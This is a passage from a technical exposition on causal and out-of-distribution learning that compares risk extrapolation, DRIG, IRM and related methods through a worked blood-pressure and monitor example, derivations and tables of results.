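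The reach for a given $\tau$ depends on how many weaker environments the data contain. With monitors of noise variance 1 and 2, MM-REx covers $s$ up to $2 + \tau$. Adding a second hospital with a monitor of variance 1 raises this limit to $2 + 2\tau$, although it shows no new kind of variation. Randomly splitting the first hospital's records into five environments instead raises it to $2 + 5\tau$. The reach of DRIG with equal weights shrinks from $1 + \gamma/2$ with one hospital of variance 1 to $1 + \gamma/3$ with two. The values of $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are therefore not comparable between datasets, or even between two ways of dividing the same data.

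The shape of the set also depends on the weaker environments. Suppose each patient has two monitors, and the pairs of noise variances in three hospitals are (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 2). The third hospital dominates, and its variances exceed those of the other two by (1, 1) and (0, 1). These differences sum to (1, 2), so MM-REx covers variances up to $2+\tau$ for the first monitor and $2+2\tau$ for the second. The set extends further for the second monitor because both of the other hospitals have a less noisy second monitor than the third hospital, but only one has a less noisy first monitor.

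Many datasets have no dominant environment. An experiment that disables one gene at a time has a natural reference in its untreated cells, but each intervention raises the noise of a different variable. DRIG's assumption is more plausible for such data. Without a dominant environment, the MM-REx objective is still an upper bound on the risk in any real environment whose noise second moments satisfy

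$$\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] \preceq \sum_e \lambda_e S_e$$

for some allowed weights $\lambda_e$. However, the allowed combinations may include matrices that no real noise can have, such as ones with negative variances.

### Environments that shift in opposite directions

The guarantee can become nearly empty if neither a weakest nor a strongest environment exists. Change the running example so that environment 1 has $t = 1$ and $s = 2$ and environment 2 has $t = 2$ and $s = 1$. The first has the noisier monitor, and the second has more noise in $Y$ itself. The risks are

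$$R_1 = (1-b)^2 + 2b^2, \qquad R_2 = 2(1-b)^2 + b^2,$$

and their difference is $R_1 - R_2 = 2b - 1$. The MM-REx objective is

$$\tfrac32\big[(1-b)^2 + b^2\big] + \big(\tfrac12 + \tau\big)\,|2b-1| .$$

Both terms are smallest at $b = 1/2$, so MM-REx returns this predictor for every $\tau$. ERM, V-REx and DRIG with equal weights return it too. Its risk is 0.75 in both training environments, and the MM-REx objective stays at 0.75 however large $\tau$ is.

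With $t = 1$ and a monitor of noise variance 10, this predictor has risk 2.75 and the causal predictor has risk 1. In the original running example, $\tau = 8$ was enough to cover this monitor, but here no value of $\tau$ is. The corners of the set in $(t, s)$ are $(1-\tau,\, 2+\tau)$ and $(2+\tau,\, 1-\tau)$, so $t + s = 3$ everywhere in the set. Extrapolation can therefore add noise to the monitor only by removing the same amount from the target. Once $\tau$ exceeds 1, each corner has a negative variance, so no real environment has its second moments. In the earlier case, by contrast, the signed measures were harmless because real environments shared their second moments.

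A third environment with $t = 1$ and $s = 1$ would restore the guarantee. The corners with the most noise become $(1-\tau,\, 2+2\tau)$ and $(2+2\tau,\, 1-\tau)$, and the set contains the environment $(1, 10)$ when $\tau \geq 8$. At $\tau = 8$, the MM-REx objective is 2.75, which equals the risk in that environment. The predictor is still $b = 1/2$, because the set also contains $(10, 1)$, where the noise in $Y$ has variance 10 and the monitor reading is very useful. An analyst who is sure that only monitors will vary should leave out the environment with $t = 2$. This leaves the two environments of the original example, for which $\tau = 8$ gives $b = 1/11$.

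An analyst can check for an ordering without knowing the causal graph, because the second-moment matrices of the observed variables $(X, Y)$ have the same ordering as those of the noise. One environment dominates another if its matrix minus the other's has no negative eigenvalue. In the two-environment example, the monitor reading $X_2$ has variance 4 in both environments, but the variance of $Y$ and its covariance with $X_2$ are each larger by 1 in environment 2. The difference between the matrices has eigenvalues 1.62, 0 and −0.62, so neither environment dominates.

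Exact orderings may be uncommon in practice, and Shen and colleagues note that their intensive care data have no reference environment. They prove their theorem under weaker conditions that allow a group of weak environments in place of a single weakest one. To test these conditions, they generated 10,000 random sets of three environments, two weak and one strong. None had a single reference environment, but 3,480 met the weaker conditions. They also show that when $\gamma$ is at least 1, the DRIG objective always lies between the worst-case risks over a smaller and a larger set. The two sets are close together when the weak environments have nearly the same noise.

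### Other losses and nonlinear models

The identities hold because, under squared loss, a linear predictor's risk is linear in the second moments of the noise. With another loss, MM-REx still computes a worst case over weighted combinations of the training distributions, but those combinations may no longer match interventions of a particular strength.

Absolute error illustrates this. If all the noise in the running example is normal, the expected absolute error is proportional to the square root of the squared-error risk. For the predictor $b = 1$, which uses only the monitor, the extrapolated risk at $\tau = 8$ is 3.77, whereas the true risk at $s = 10$ is 2.52. A monitor would need $s = 22.4$ to produce the extrapolated risk for $b = 1$, but $s = 13.3$ to produce it for $b = 1/3$, so no single monitor has the extrapolated risk for both predictors. The objective is conservative here, overstating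 the true risk, because the risk grows more and more slowly as $s$ rises.

If the risk grows ever faster with $s$, extrapolation instead underestimates it. When the loss is the fourth power of the error and $b = 1$, the extrapolated risk at $s = 10$ is 84, but the true risk is 300. The same problem arises under squared loss if the predictor is nonlinear. For example, if the predictor includes the square of the monitor reading, its risk depends on fourth moments of the noise.

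Colored MNIST avoids this difficulty because its whole distribution is a linear function of the share of mismatched colours. Extrapolation is therefore exact for any model and any loss that averages over examples, as long as the extrapolated share lies between 0 and 1.

*Causal Regularization* extends part of the linear theory to counts that follow a Poisson distribution by dividing each squared error by the predicted mean. The causal coefficients then have the same risk under every shift of the inputs, so a penalty on risk differences still makes sense. The paper does not derive a worst-case guarantee for this case and says that one would need further assumptions. Even in linear models, its guarantee covers only additive shifts. If an intervention changes the inputs in another way, the method protects only against the part of the change that an additive shift can reproduce.

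Shen and colleagues apply the DRIG objective to nonlinear models without a supporting theorem. In their simulations, the observed input was a nonlinear function of a hidden feature that followed a linear causal model. DRIG with cubic polynomials had the lowest test error among the methods they compared. They chose this setting partly to avoid test inputs outside the range of the training data, where nothing constrains a flexible model's predictions.

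An exact identity for nonlinear predictors appears in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026). For any predictor $g$ under squared loss, the paper adds a penalty $\lambda\,\mathcal{T}^e(g)$ to the risk in environment $e$ and shows that the total equals

$$\sup_h \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{Q_h^e}\big[(Y - g(X))^2\big] - \frac{\|h\|^2}{4\lambda} \Big\},$$

where $Q_h^e$ is the environment's distribution after a perturbation $h$ and $\|h\|$ measures the size of the perturbation. In place of a fixed limit on its size, each perturbation has a cost, which falls as $\lambda$ grows. The method averages these worst cases over the environments, with a separate perturbation in each. Its guarantee therefore concerns changes to each training environment on its own, whereas MM-REx and DRIG guard against larger versions of the differences between environments.

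## When equal risks recover the causal predictor

If an equal-risk predictor exists, MM-REx and V-REx approach the one with the lowest risk (the minimal equal-risk predictor) as $\tau$ and $\kappa$ grow. In the running example, this is the causal predictor. With other data, there can be many equal-risk predictors, and the causal predictor may not be one of them.

### Equal risks, equal residuals and equal regressions

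Two related methods compare more than the one number per environment that equality of risks uses. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, compares the whole distribution of the residuals, the differences between $Y$ and the prediction. IRM compares the best final predictor on a representation $\varphi(X)$ of the inputs. For squared and logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues prove that the same final predictor is best in every environment exactly when, for any two environments and every value $z$ that occurs in both, the average of $Y$ given $\varphi(X) = z$ is equal.

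Equal residual distributions imply equal risks, because squared error depends only on the residual. Variants of the running example show that none of the other five implications between these conditions holds.

| Training environments | Predictor | Risks | Residual distributions | Best regression of Y on the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1; s = 1 and 2 | b = 0 | 1 and 1 | same | same |
| t = 1 and 2; s = 1 | b = 0 | 1 and 2 | different | same |
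| t = 1 and 2; s = 1 | b = 1 | 1 and 1 | same | different |
| t = 1; one monitor unbiased with s = 10, the other reading 3 units too high with s = 1 | b = 0.5 | 2.75 and 2.75 | different | different |

When the target noise $t$ varies, the causal predictor meets IRM's condition but has unequal risks. The predictor $b = 1$, which uses only the monitor reading, has equal risks and equal residuals but fails IRM's condition, because the best coefficient on $X_2$ changes from 2/3 to 3/4. As in the previous section, every $f_b$ has equal risks under the biased monitor and the noisy monitor, but the residuals differ because the biased monitor shifts them and the noisy one spreads them out.

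The full ICP condition also requires the residual to be independent of the inputs the predictor uses. This rules out $b = 1$, because its residual is $-N_2$ and $N_2$ is a component of $X_2$. With this requirement, the average of $Y$ given those inputs is the same linear function in every environment, so ICP's condition implies IRM's.

### The original theorems

In linear models with squared error, equal risks are thus the weakest of the three conditions, apart from IRM's, which is not comparable. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves that they can still identify the causal predictor under three assumptions. The inputs must include every direct cause of $Y$. The environments must differ only through interventions on the inputs, which do not change the mechanism or noise of $Y$. Finally, $Y$ must be homoskedastic, meaning that it is equally predictable from its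 causes at every input value.

The last assumption is needed even when the mechanism of $Y$ never changes. Suppose blood pressure has a noise variance of 1 at low doses and 3 at high doses. The causal predictor then has a risk of 2 in a hospital that gives half its patients a high dose, and 2.6 in a hospital that gives 80% of its patients a high dose. Requiring equal risks would reject the causal predictor, even though it is correct in both hospitals.

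Theorem 1 concerns linear models with squared error and normal noise. It assumes three environments for each input $X_j$, each of which fixes $X_j$ at a different value. Such an intervention, written $do(X_j = x)$, cuts the input off from its usual causes. To see why three values suffice, let $\alpha$ be the causal coefficients minus the predictor's coefficients. The residual is then

$$\sum_i \alpha_i X_i + N_Y .$$

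Suppose some entries of $\alpha$ are not zero. Among the inputs with nonzero entries, choose an $X_j$ that is not a cause, direct or indirect, of any of the others. Fixing $X_j$ at $x$ then changes nothing else in the residual. If $W$ denotes the rest of the residual, the risk is

$$\alpha_j^2 x^2 + 2\alpha_j\,\mathbb{E}[W]\,x + \mathbb{E}[W^2].$$

This is a quadratic in $x$, so it takes any given value at most twice. Three different values of $x$ therefore cannot all give the same risk unless $\alpha_j = 0$, which contradicts the choice of $X_j$. So $\alpha$ must be zero, and the causal predictor is the only equal-risk predictor.

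In the running example, a predictor $a_1X_1 + a_2X_2$ has risk $(1-a_1)^2 + 1 + a_2^2x^2$ when an intervention fixes the monitor reading at $x$. The risks at $x = 3$ and $x = -3$ are equal for every $a_2$. If we add a third value, such as $x = 5$, all three risks are equal only when $a_2 = 0$. The theorem needs $3d$ environments for $d$ inputs. An experimenter might be able to arrange that many, but a collection of hospitals will rarely provide them.

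Theorem 2 covers nonlinear models but assumes equal risks over all possible interventions on the inputs. The predictor outputs a probability distribution for $Y$, and the loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule such as log loss, meaning that only the true distribution minimizes the expected loss. Suppose a predictor $g$ differs from the causal mechanism at some input $x$. Then $g$ has a higher risk than the causal mechanism in the environment that fixes $X = x$. If $g$ has equal risks across environments, its risk is higher in all of them, so $g$ is not the minimal equal-risk predictor.

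The paper offers this theorem only as insight, since no dataset contains infinitely many environments. The argument also does little to show the value of extrapolation, because group DRO over the same set of environments would recover the causal mechanism without negative weights. The causal mechanism has the same risk in all these environments, and every other predictor has a higher risk in at least one of them. ERM might not recover it, because its solution depends on how common each environment is. If nearly all the data came from the two training environments of Colored MNIST, ERM would still use colour.

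A single fixed-value intervention can also be enough. After $do(X_2 = 5)$, the monitor reading carries no information about blood pressure, so least squares in that environment gives the causal predictor without extrapolation. Extrapolation matters more when the interventions only weaken the link between $Y$ and its effects, as a noisier monitor does.

### Weaker conditions

Theorem 1 uses only the equality of the risks. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) shows that also requiring minimal risk allows weaker conditions. Its method minimizes a high quantile of the risk across environments and approaches the minimal equal-risk predictor as that quantile approaches the maximum.

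Their theorem assumes that $Y$ is a linear function of the inputs plus noise $N_Y$, that the predictor is linear with squared error, and that the causal predictor has equal risks. It does not require a linear model for how the inputs arise. Expanding the square of the residual and subtracting the causal risk $\mathbb{E}[N_Y^2]$ gives the excess risk in environment $e$,

$$\alpha^\top \mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]\,\alpha + 2\,\alpha^\top \mathbb{E}_e[X N_Y].$$

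The causal predictor has zero excess risk in every environment. A minimal equal-risk predictor has the same excess risk in every environment, and that excess risk is at most zero because the predictor must do at least as well as the causal one. If $\alpha = 0$ is the only solution to these two conditions, the minimal equal-risk predictor is the causal predictor.

In the running example, the excess risk is

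$$\alpha_1^2 + 2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + (2+s)\,\alpha_2^2 + 2\alpha_2 .$$

The risk changes by $\alpha_2^2$ between $s = 1$ and $s = 2$, so equal risks require $\alpha_2 = 0$. The remaining condition is $\alpha_1^2 \le 0$, so $\alpha_1 = 0$. Two environments are enough to recover the causal predictor here, even though neither intervenes on $X_1$. Requiring equal risks removes the monitor from the predictor, and minimizing the risk then sets the coefficient on the dose.

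Eastwood and colleagues show that a baseline environment plus one further environment per input is enough to meet the condition. Each further environment can fix its input at a value other than the baseline mean, shift it by a constant, or change the variance of its noise. Only the effects of $Y$ need such interventions. For the other inputs, it is enough that none is a linear combination of the rest.

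Rescaling an input is different, because one rescaled environment may not be enough to recover the causal predictor. Suppose both training monitors have $s = 1$, but the second doubles every reading. The minimal equal-risk predictor is then $0.579X_1 + 0.316X_2$, whose risk is 0.579 in both environments, below the causal predictor's risk of 1. On a monitor that triples every reading, its risk is 1.18. Adding that third monitor to the training data would recover the causal predictor, because the risk is a quadratic function of the scale and cannot be equal at three scales unless the coefficient on $X_2$ is zero.

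The excess-risk argument holds even if $N_Y$ depends on the inputs. A hidden variable may therefore affect both the inputs and $Y$, as long as the variance of $N_Y$ stays the same and the equations still have only one solution.

### Counting environments

Requiring equal risks across $m$ environments gives $m-1$ equations, and a linear predictor with $d$ inputs has $d$ coefficients. If $m-1$ is smaller than $d$, the equations usually leave a surface of equal-risk predictors, and minimizing risk selects among them. This favours predictors that use any effect of $Y$ that is informative in the training data and whose changes across environments happen to cancel out.

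Suppose each patient has two monitors, with weights $b_2$ and $b_3$ in the predictor and the remaining weight on the dose. One hospital's monitors have noise variances (1, 2) and the other's have (2, 1). The risks are

$$(1-b_2-b_3)^2 + b_2^2 + 2b_3^2 \quad\text{and}\quad (1-b_2-b_3)^2 + 2b_2^2 + b_3^2 ,$$

which are equal whenever $b_2$ and $b_3$ have the same size. The minimal equal-risk predictor has $b_2 = b_3 = 2/7$ and a risk of 0.43 in both hospitals. In a new hospital where both monitors have noise variance 10, its risk is 1.82, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. A third training hospital with variances (1, 1) would supply a second equation, and the only solution would then be $b_2 = b_3 = 0$.

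Equal risks can remove more monitors than the number of equations suggests if one environment dominates another in the sense of the previous section. With variances (1, 1) and (2, 2), the risks differ by $b_2^2 + b_3^2$, which is zero only if both weights are zero, so one equation removes both monitors. It would also remove twenty monitors if all twenty became noisier. One equation may not be enough if some effects of $Y$ become noisier while others become less noisy.

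Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, derive a sharp threshold for the number of training environments IRM needs in a classification model. The inputs are a linear mixture of invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and $d_e$ environmental features, whose means for each label vary between environments. Apart from degenerate cases, IRM with linear models recovers the best invariant predictor when there are more than $d_e$ environments. When there are $d_e$ or fewer and the means are linearly independent, IRM's optimum uses environmental features.

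They extend the negative half of this result to V-REx when the environments also have equal variances. Some predictor that uses environmental features then has a lower V-REx objective than the best invariant predictor at every penalty strength. They do not prove the positive half for V-REx.

A small example shows how such a predictor arises. Let the label $y$ be $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and let two environmental features have variance 1 and means $y\,(2, 1)$ in one environment and $y\,(1, 2)$ in the other. The sum of the two features has the same distribution given the label in both environments. Classifying by its sign gives an error rate of 1.7% in each, whereas an invariant feature with mean $y$ and variance 1 gives 15.9%. The sum therefore satisfies equality of risks, and minimizing risk selects it over the invariant feature. In a new environment with means $y\,(-2, 0)$, the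 sum's error rate is 92%.

Real data may require fewer environments than these counts suggest. The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues also requires a number of environments that grows with the size of the representation, but two were often enough in their experiments. They suggest that in such problems only the causal representation gives matching regressions in two different environments.

### When the noise in the target varies

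All these positive results assume that the causal predictor has equal risks. Now let the two training environments have $t = 1$ and $t = 2$, with the same monitor, $s = 1$, in both. Patients in the second hospital respond less predictably to the drug. The risks are

$$R_1 = (1-b)^2 + b^2, \qquad R_2 = 2(1-b)^2 + b^2 .$$

Their difference is $(1-b)^2$, so the only equal-risk predictor of the form $f_b$ is $b = 1$. This is the anticausal predictor, which ignores the dose and repeats the monitor reading. Environment 2 has the larger risk at every other $b$, and the MM-REx objective is

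$$(1+\tau)R_2 - \tau R_1 = (2+\tau)(1-b)^2 + b^2 ,$$

with its minimum at

$$b = \frac{2+\tau}{3+\tau}.$$

Group DRO gives $b = 2/3$, and more extrapolation moves the predictor further from the causal value of 0. The next table shows how the predictors perform in an environment with a much noisier monitor and in one with much noisier patients.

| Predictor | b | Risk at t = 1, s = 10 | Risk at t = 10, s = 1 |
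|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Pooled ERM | 0.600 | 3.76 | 1.96 |
| Group DRO | 0.667 | 4.56 | 1.56 |
| MM-REx, τ = 8 | 0.909 | 8.27 | 0.91 |
| MM-REx, τ → ∞ | 1.000 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

Extrapolation magnifies whatever varied between the training environments. Here the target noise varied, so MM-REx at $\tau = 8$ is the minimax predictor for values of $t$ up to 10. If future hospitals differ in how their patients respond but keep the same monitor, relying on the monitor is right, and the causal predictor has unbounded risk. DRIG's limit for large $\gamma$ likewise differed from the causal predictor when the interventions also acted on $Y$.

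An analyst cannot tell from the training risks alone which case applies. At $\tau = 8$ they are 0.835 and 0.843 in this example, the same as when only the monitor varied. An analyst who knows that $X_1$ contains all the causes can regress $Y$ on $X_1$ in each environment and compare the residual variances, which estimate $t$. If these clearly differ, equal risks will not recover the causal predictor.

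If only the variance of the dose differs between hospitals, every $f_b$ has the same risk in each hospital, and the minimal equal-risk predictor is $b = t/(t+s)$, which is 1/2 when both noise variances are 1. This is the ordinary least squares solution, and it does no harm as long as the monitor stays the same. If $t$ and $s$ are both 1 in environment 1 and both 2 in environment 2, every $f_b$ has twice the risk in environment 2, so no equal-risk predictor exists and MM-REx returns $b = 1/2$ for every $\tau$.

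IRM recovers the causal predictor when only $t$ varies, so it is the better choice for finding causes under varying target noise. Equal risks are the better criterion for keeping performance stable under that variation.

### Simulations with linear models

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tests both cases in simulations that Arjovsky and colleagues designed. In these linear models, some inputs cause $Y$ and others are effects of it, and some versions add a hidden variable. The table gives the average squared error of the fitted weights over seven trials. The last column gives the results of an attempted correction, which subtracts the variance of $Y$ in each environment from its risk.

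| Noise that varies | Hidden variable | Weights on | IRM | Risk extrapolation | With the variance of Y as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of Y | no | causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
| Effects of Y | no | effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| Effects of Y | yes | causes | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.915 |
| Effects of Y | yes | effects | 0.006 | 0.004 | 1.113 |
| Y itself | no | causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
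| Y itself | no | effects | 0.103 | 19.152 | 1.036 |

When the noise in the effects varies, risk extrapolation recovers the causal weights about as well as IRM, even with a hidden variable. When the target noise varies, the method's weights on the effects are badly wrong. In further simulations where each input mixes causes and effects, risk extrapolation's error in the causal weights is 0.007 when the noise in the effects varies. When the target noise varies, its error is 7.8, compared with 0.039 for IRM.

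When the target noise varied and the inputs were unmixed, the fitted models' weights on the causes were still nearly right, although the example with one cause and one effect suggests that the models would switch from causes to effects. The paper's mathematical analysis covers only one cause and one effect, so it does not explain the size of the errors with several causes and effects.

When the target noise varied, the correction reduced the error in the effects' weights from 19.2 to 1.0 but raised the error in the causes' weights. It also ruined the results that had been good without it. The correction would have worked in the running example with varying $t$, because the variance of $Y$ is $1+t$ and subtracting it gives the causal predictor an adjusted risk of −1 in both environments.

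But the variance of $Y$ also depends on the inputs. If the variance of the dose rises from 1 to 2 while $t$ stays at 1, the causal predictor's risks are equal before the correction but become −1 and −2 after it. The simulations allow the variance of the causes to change between environments, which may explain why the correction did damage. The noise variance $t$ would be a correct baseline, but estimating it requires already knowing the causal predictor.

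### Nonlinear models

Equal risks constrain a nonlinear model much less than a linear one, because a nonlinear model can behave differently on different parts of the input space. Arjovsky and colleagues could not find a nonlinear version of their conditions on the environments that would guarantee recovery, and left the problem open. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a case in which both IRM and V-REx can fail badly.

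The model still has invariant and environmental features, but the inputs can be any invertible function of them. With many environmental features, nearly all the training data lie in balls around the training means. One can then construct a predictor that uses only invariant features inside the balls and behaves like ERM outside them. This predictor agrees with the best invariant predictor on all but a tiny share $p$ of the training data. Its error rates in different environments therefore differ by at most about $p$, so the V-REx penalty on them is of order $p^2$.

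With 500 environmental features of variance 1 and balls of radius about 27, the bound puts $p$ below two in ten million. An analyst would need millions of examples to have a fair chance of seeing the difference. In a new environment whose mean is far enough from the training means, almost every input lies outside the balls, and the model acts like ERM. If the environmental features' correlation with the label is also strong and reversed there, the model's error rate can exceed 97%.

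This result shows that the training objective barely distinguishes the two predictors, but not that gradient-based training would find the bad one. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction relies on environments that hardly overlap. In Colored MNIST, every environment contains the same kinds of digits in both colours, so a model cannot recognize the test environment from a single image and switch its behaviour. For hospitals, the overlap depends on the inputs, since two scanners may produce images that never look alike even if the patients are similar.

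### Failures specific to IRM

Kamath and colleagues found another failure that affects only the practical version of IRM. Full IRM allows any function as the final predictor, but the practical version tests only whether rescaling the model's output would lower the risk. In an example from their two-bit version of Colored MNIST, shape disagrees with the label in 10% of cases, while colour disagrees in 20% in one training environment and 25% in the other. The loss is half the squared error.

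| Predictor | Loss, 20% mismatch | Loss, 25% mismatch | Loss, 90% mismatch (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM (shape only) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the rescaling test | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The rescaling test selects a predictor that still uses colour and does worse than ERM in the test environment. More training environments of this kind would not help. The test gives one equation per environment, linear in the share of mismatched colours, so a predictor that passes at two shares passes at all of them. Let $u$ be the model's output when shape and colour both suggest class 1, and $v$ its output when only shape does. The solutions with $u \ne v$ satisfy $u + v = 1.25$, and the selected predictor has $u = 0.956$ and $v = 0.294$.

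Its risks are not equal, however, so requiring exactly equal risks would rule it out. The loss is linear in the share of mismatched colours, so the risks are equal only when the slope is zero, which means either $u = v$ or $u + v = 2.5$. The lowest loss is 0.18 in the first case and 0.28 in the second. The equal-risk predictor with the lowest loss is therefore the shape-only one, and two environments are enough to find it.

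Kamath and colleagues raise two further problems for IRM. When the predictors that meet IRM's condition have unequal risks, IRM may choose one that does worse in new environments. IRM is also very sensitive to sampling error, because a predictor that is exactly invariant in the population may fail the condition in a finite sample. Requiring exactly equal risks has a similar problem, since estimated risks will differ even when the true ones are equal.

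A later reply, *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), reverses IRM's condition by requiring the model's average output for each value of $Y$ to be the same in every environment. On two versions of Colored MNIST, this method's best test risks were 0.64 and 0.29, compared with 0.69 and 0.47 for the trainable version of IRM, 1.44 and 0.73 for ERM, and 0.58 and 0.24 for an oracle. The reversed condition would not help in the running example. A noisier monitor still gives the correct reading on average for any given blood pressure, so every $f_b$ meets the condition, including those that rely on the monitor.

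## Shifts that the training environments never showed

Reweighting the environments can only rescale existing differences between them, so the convex hull and the extrapolated set omit the same kinds of shift, however large $\tau$ is.

### An effect whose noise stays the same

Add a second monitor to the running example, $X_3 = Y + N_3$, and let $r$ be the variance of $N_3$. The first monitor still has $s = 1$ in environment 1 and $s = 2$ in environment 2, but the second has $r = 1$ in both. A predictor with weights $b_2$ and $b_3$ on the monitors and the remaining weight on the dose has risk

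$$(1-b_2-b_3)^2 + s\,b_2^2 + r\,b_3^2 .$$

MM-REx replaces $s$ with $2+\tau$ and leaves $r$ at 1, so its solution is

$$b_2 = \frac{1}{5+2\tau}, \qquad b_3 = \frac{2+\tau}{5+2\tau}.$$

| Predictor | b₂ | b₃ | Risk in environment 1 | Risk in environment 2 | Risk at s = 10, r = 1 | Risk at s = 1, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.344 | 0.406 | 0.906 | 1.609 |
| Group DRO | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.360 | 0.400 | 0.720 | 1.800 |
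| MM-REx, τ = 8 | 0.048 | 0.476 | 0.456 | 0.458 | 0.476 | 2.497 |
| MM-REx, τ → ∞ | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 2.750 |
| Causal | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Extrapolation removes the first monitor from the predictor, as intended, but half of the weight stays on the second. The predictor's risk is 0.5 in training but rises to 2.75 if the second monitor's noise variance rises to 10. The causal predictor has lower risk once that variance exceeds 3. V-REx has the same limitation, because the two training risks differ by $b_2^2$ regardless of $b_3$.

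Extrapolation also makes this weakness worse than it was under ERM. It shifts part of the first monitor's weight to the second, which looks perfectly stable in the training data. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this point in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. A predictor that is minimax for one set of interventions has a worst-case risk no higher than the causal predictor's over any subset of that set. If the real interventions fall outside the set, the minimax predictor can do worse than the causal predictor, even in linear models.

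### A check to run before training

In linear models, an analyst can look for such gaps before fitting anything. Compute the matrix of second moments $\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]$ of the inputs in each environment and subtract one from the other. The difference $G$ is the matrix that determined the risk difference $(\beta-\beta_c)^\top G(\beta-\beta_c)$ when interventions act only on the inputs. For the inputs $(X_1, X_2, X_3)$ of the extended example,

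$$G = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&4&2\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&3&2\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The null space of $G$, the set of vectors that $G$ maps to zero, contains every vector whose middle entry is zero. The limiting MM-REx predictor has coefficients $(\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12)$, which differ from the causal coefficients $(1,0,0)$ by $(-\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12)$. This difference lies in the null space, so no value of $\tau$ penalizes the error.

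There is no protection against shifts along a null direction, but such shifts are not always harmful. The dose also has a row of zeros in $G$, yet a change in dosing is harmless here. Raising every dose by one unit raises the pressure and both monitor readings by one unit, so a predictor whose coefficients sum to one also raises its prediction by one unit. A new shift causes harm only if it has a component along the error in the coefficients.

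Checking each input's variance separately is not enough. Suppose that the second hospital's power supply adds the same random error, of variance 1, to both monitors, whose own noise stays at variance 1. Suppose also that the second monitor reports on a doubled scale, so that without this error $X_3 = 2Y + N_3$. Both monitors have now become noisier, but the block of $G$ for the two monitors is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

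with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The eigenvalue of zero belongs to the direction $(1,-1)$. The difference $X_3 - X_2 = Y + N_3 - N_2$ cancels the shared error and still measures blood pressure, and the minimal equal-risk predictor uses it: $\tfrac23X_1 + \tfrac13(X_3 - X_2)$, with a risk of 0.67 in both hospitals. In a new hospital where the first monitor's own noise variance is 10, its risk is 1.67, compared with 1 for the causal predictor.

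With more than two environments, we can subtract one environment's matrix from each of the others, stack the differences vertically, and look for vectors that the stacked matrix maps to zero. Adding the differences instead could make positive and negative changes cancel.

*Causal Regularization* connects this rank to the causal Dantzig estimator, which solves $G\beta = Z$, where $Z$ is the change in $\mathbb{E}[XY]$ between environments. The solution is unique only if $G$ has full rank. In the extended example, $Z$ is zero, so the equation gives $\beta_2 = 0$ but doesn't determine the other two coefficients. With a finite penalty, the regularized estimator remains well defined and consistent as long as the pooled second-moment matrix has full rank. Its guarantee then still holds, but only for shifts in directions present in the training data.

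The check has three limitations:

- Full rank does not guarantee protection if $G$ has eigenvalues of both signs. When one monitor became noisier and the other less noisy, their contributions to the risk difference cancelled although neither direction was null.
- The inputs alone cannot show which mechanism changed. In the extended example, raising the target noise $t$ from 1 to 2 produces the same block of ones as an error shared by two monitors with equal scales. Adding $Y$ to the matrix separates the two cases, because only the target noise changes the variance of $Y$.
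- Estimated eigenvalues are never exactly zero. With normal data and 1,000 patients per hospital, the estimated change in the second moment of $X_3$ has a standard deviation of about 0.19 even though the true change is zero. Shuffling the hospital labels and recomputing $G$ shows how large an eigenvalue chance alone produces.

Unlabelled inputs from the deployment site make the check more informative. Kostin and colleagues point out that the analyst can use them to bound the test shift directly. If the new hospital's second-moment matrix differs from the training matrices along a null direction, the gap matters for that hospital.

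### The best worst case that any method can achieve

When the test shifts include unseen directions, the training data no longer determine the worst-case risk. Kostin and colleagues call this risk partially identified and ask how well any method could do. In their model, the inputs and target in environment $e$ are

$$X = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y = \beta_c^\top X + \xi .$$

This is the additive-shift model of *Causal Regularization* with any number of environments. The shift $A_e$ is zero in the reference environment, and the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ may be correlated, so the inputs can include effects of $Y$. The training data identify $\beta_c$ only along the directions in which some training environment shifted the inputs. Many causal models therefore fit the same data but imply different outcomes in the other directions.

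The data from the extended example, for instance, also fit a model in which $X_3$ lowers $Y$ with a coefficient of −1 and a hidden variable makes the two rise together. No training environment shifted $X_3$ by itself, so no observation contradicts this model. If a new hospital's $X_3$ shifts by $A$, then $Y$ falls by $A$ under this model, but a predictor with $b_3 = \tfrac12$ raises its prediction by $A/2$, so its error is $1.5A$.

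Kostin and colleagues take the worst case over all causal models that fit the training data, as well as over all allowed shifts. To keep this finite, the analyst must supply a bound $C$ on the length of $\beta_c$. Let $\gamma'$ be the largest mean square of the shift in each unseen direction. In the extended example with $C = 1$, unlimited noise in the first monitor and an unseen shift only in the second, $b_2$ must be zero and the worst-case risk is

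$$\gamma'\,(1+|b_3|)^2 + (1-b_3)^2 + b_3^2 .$$

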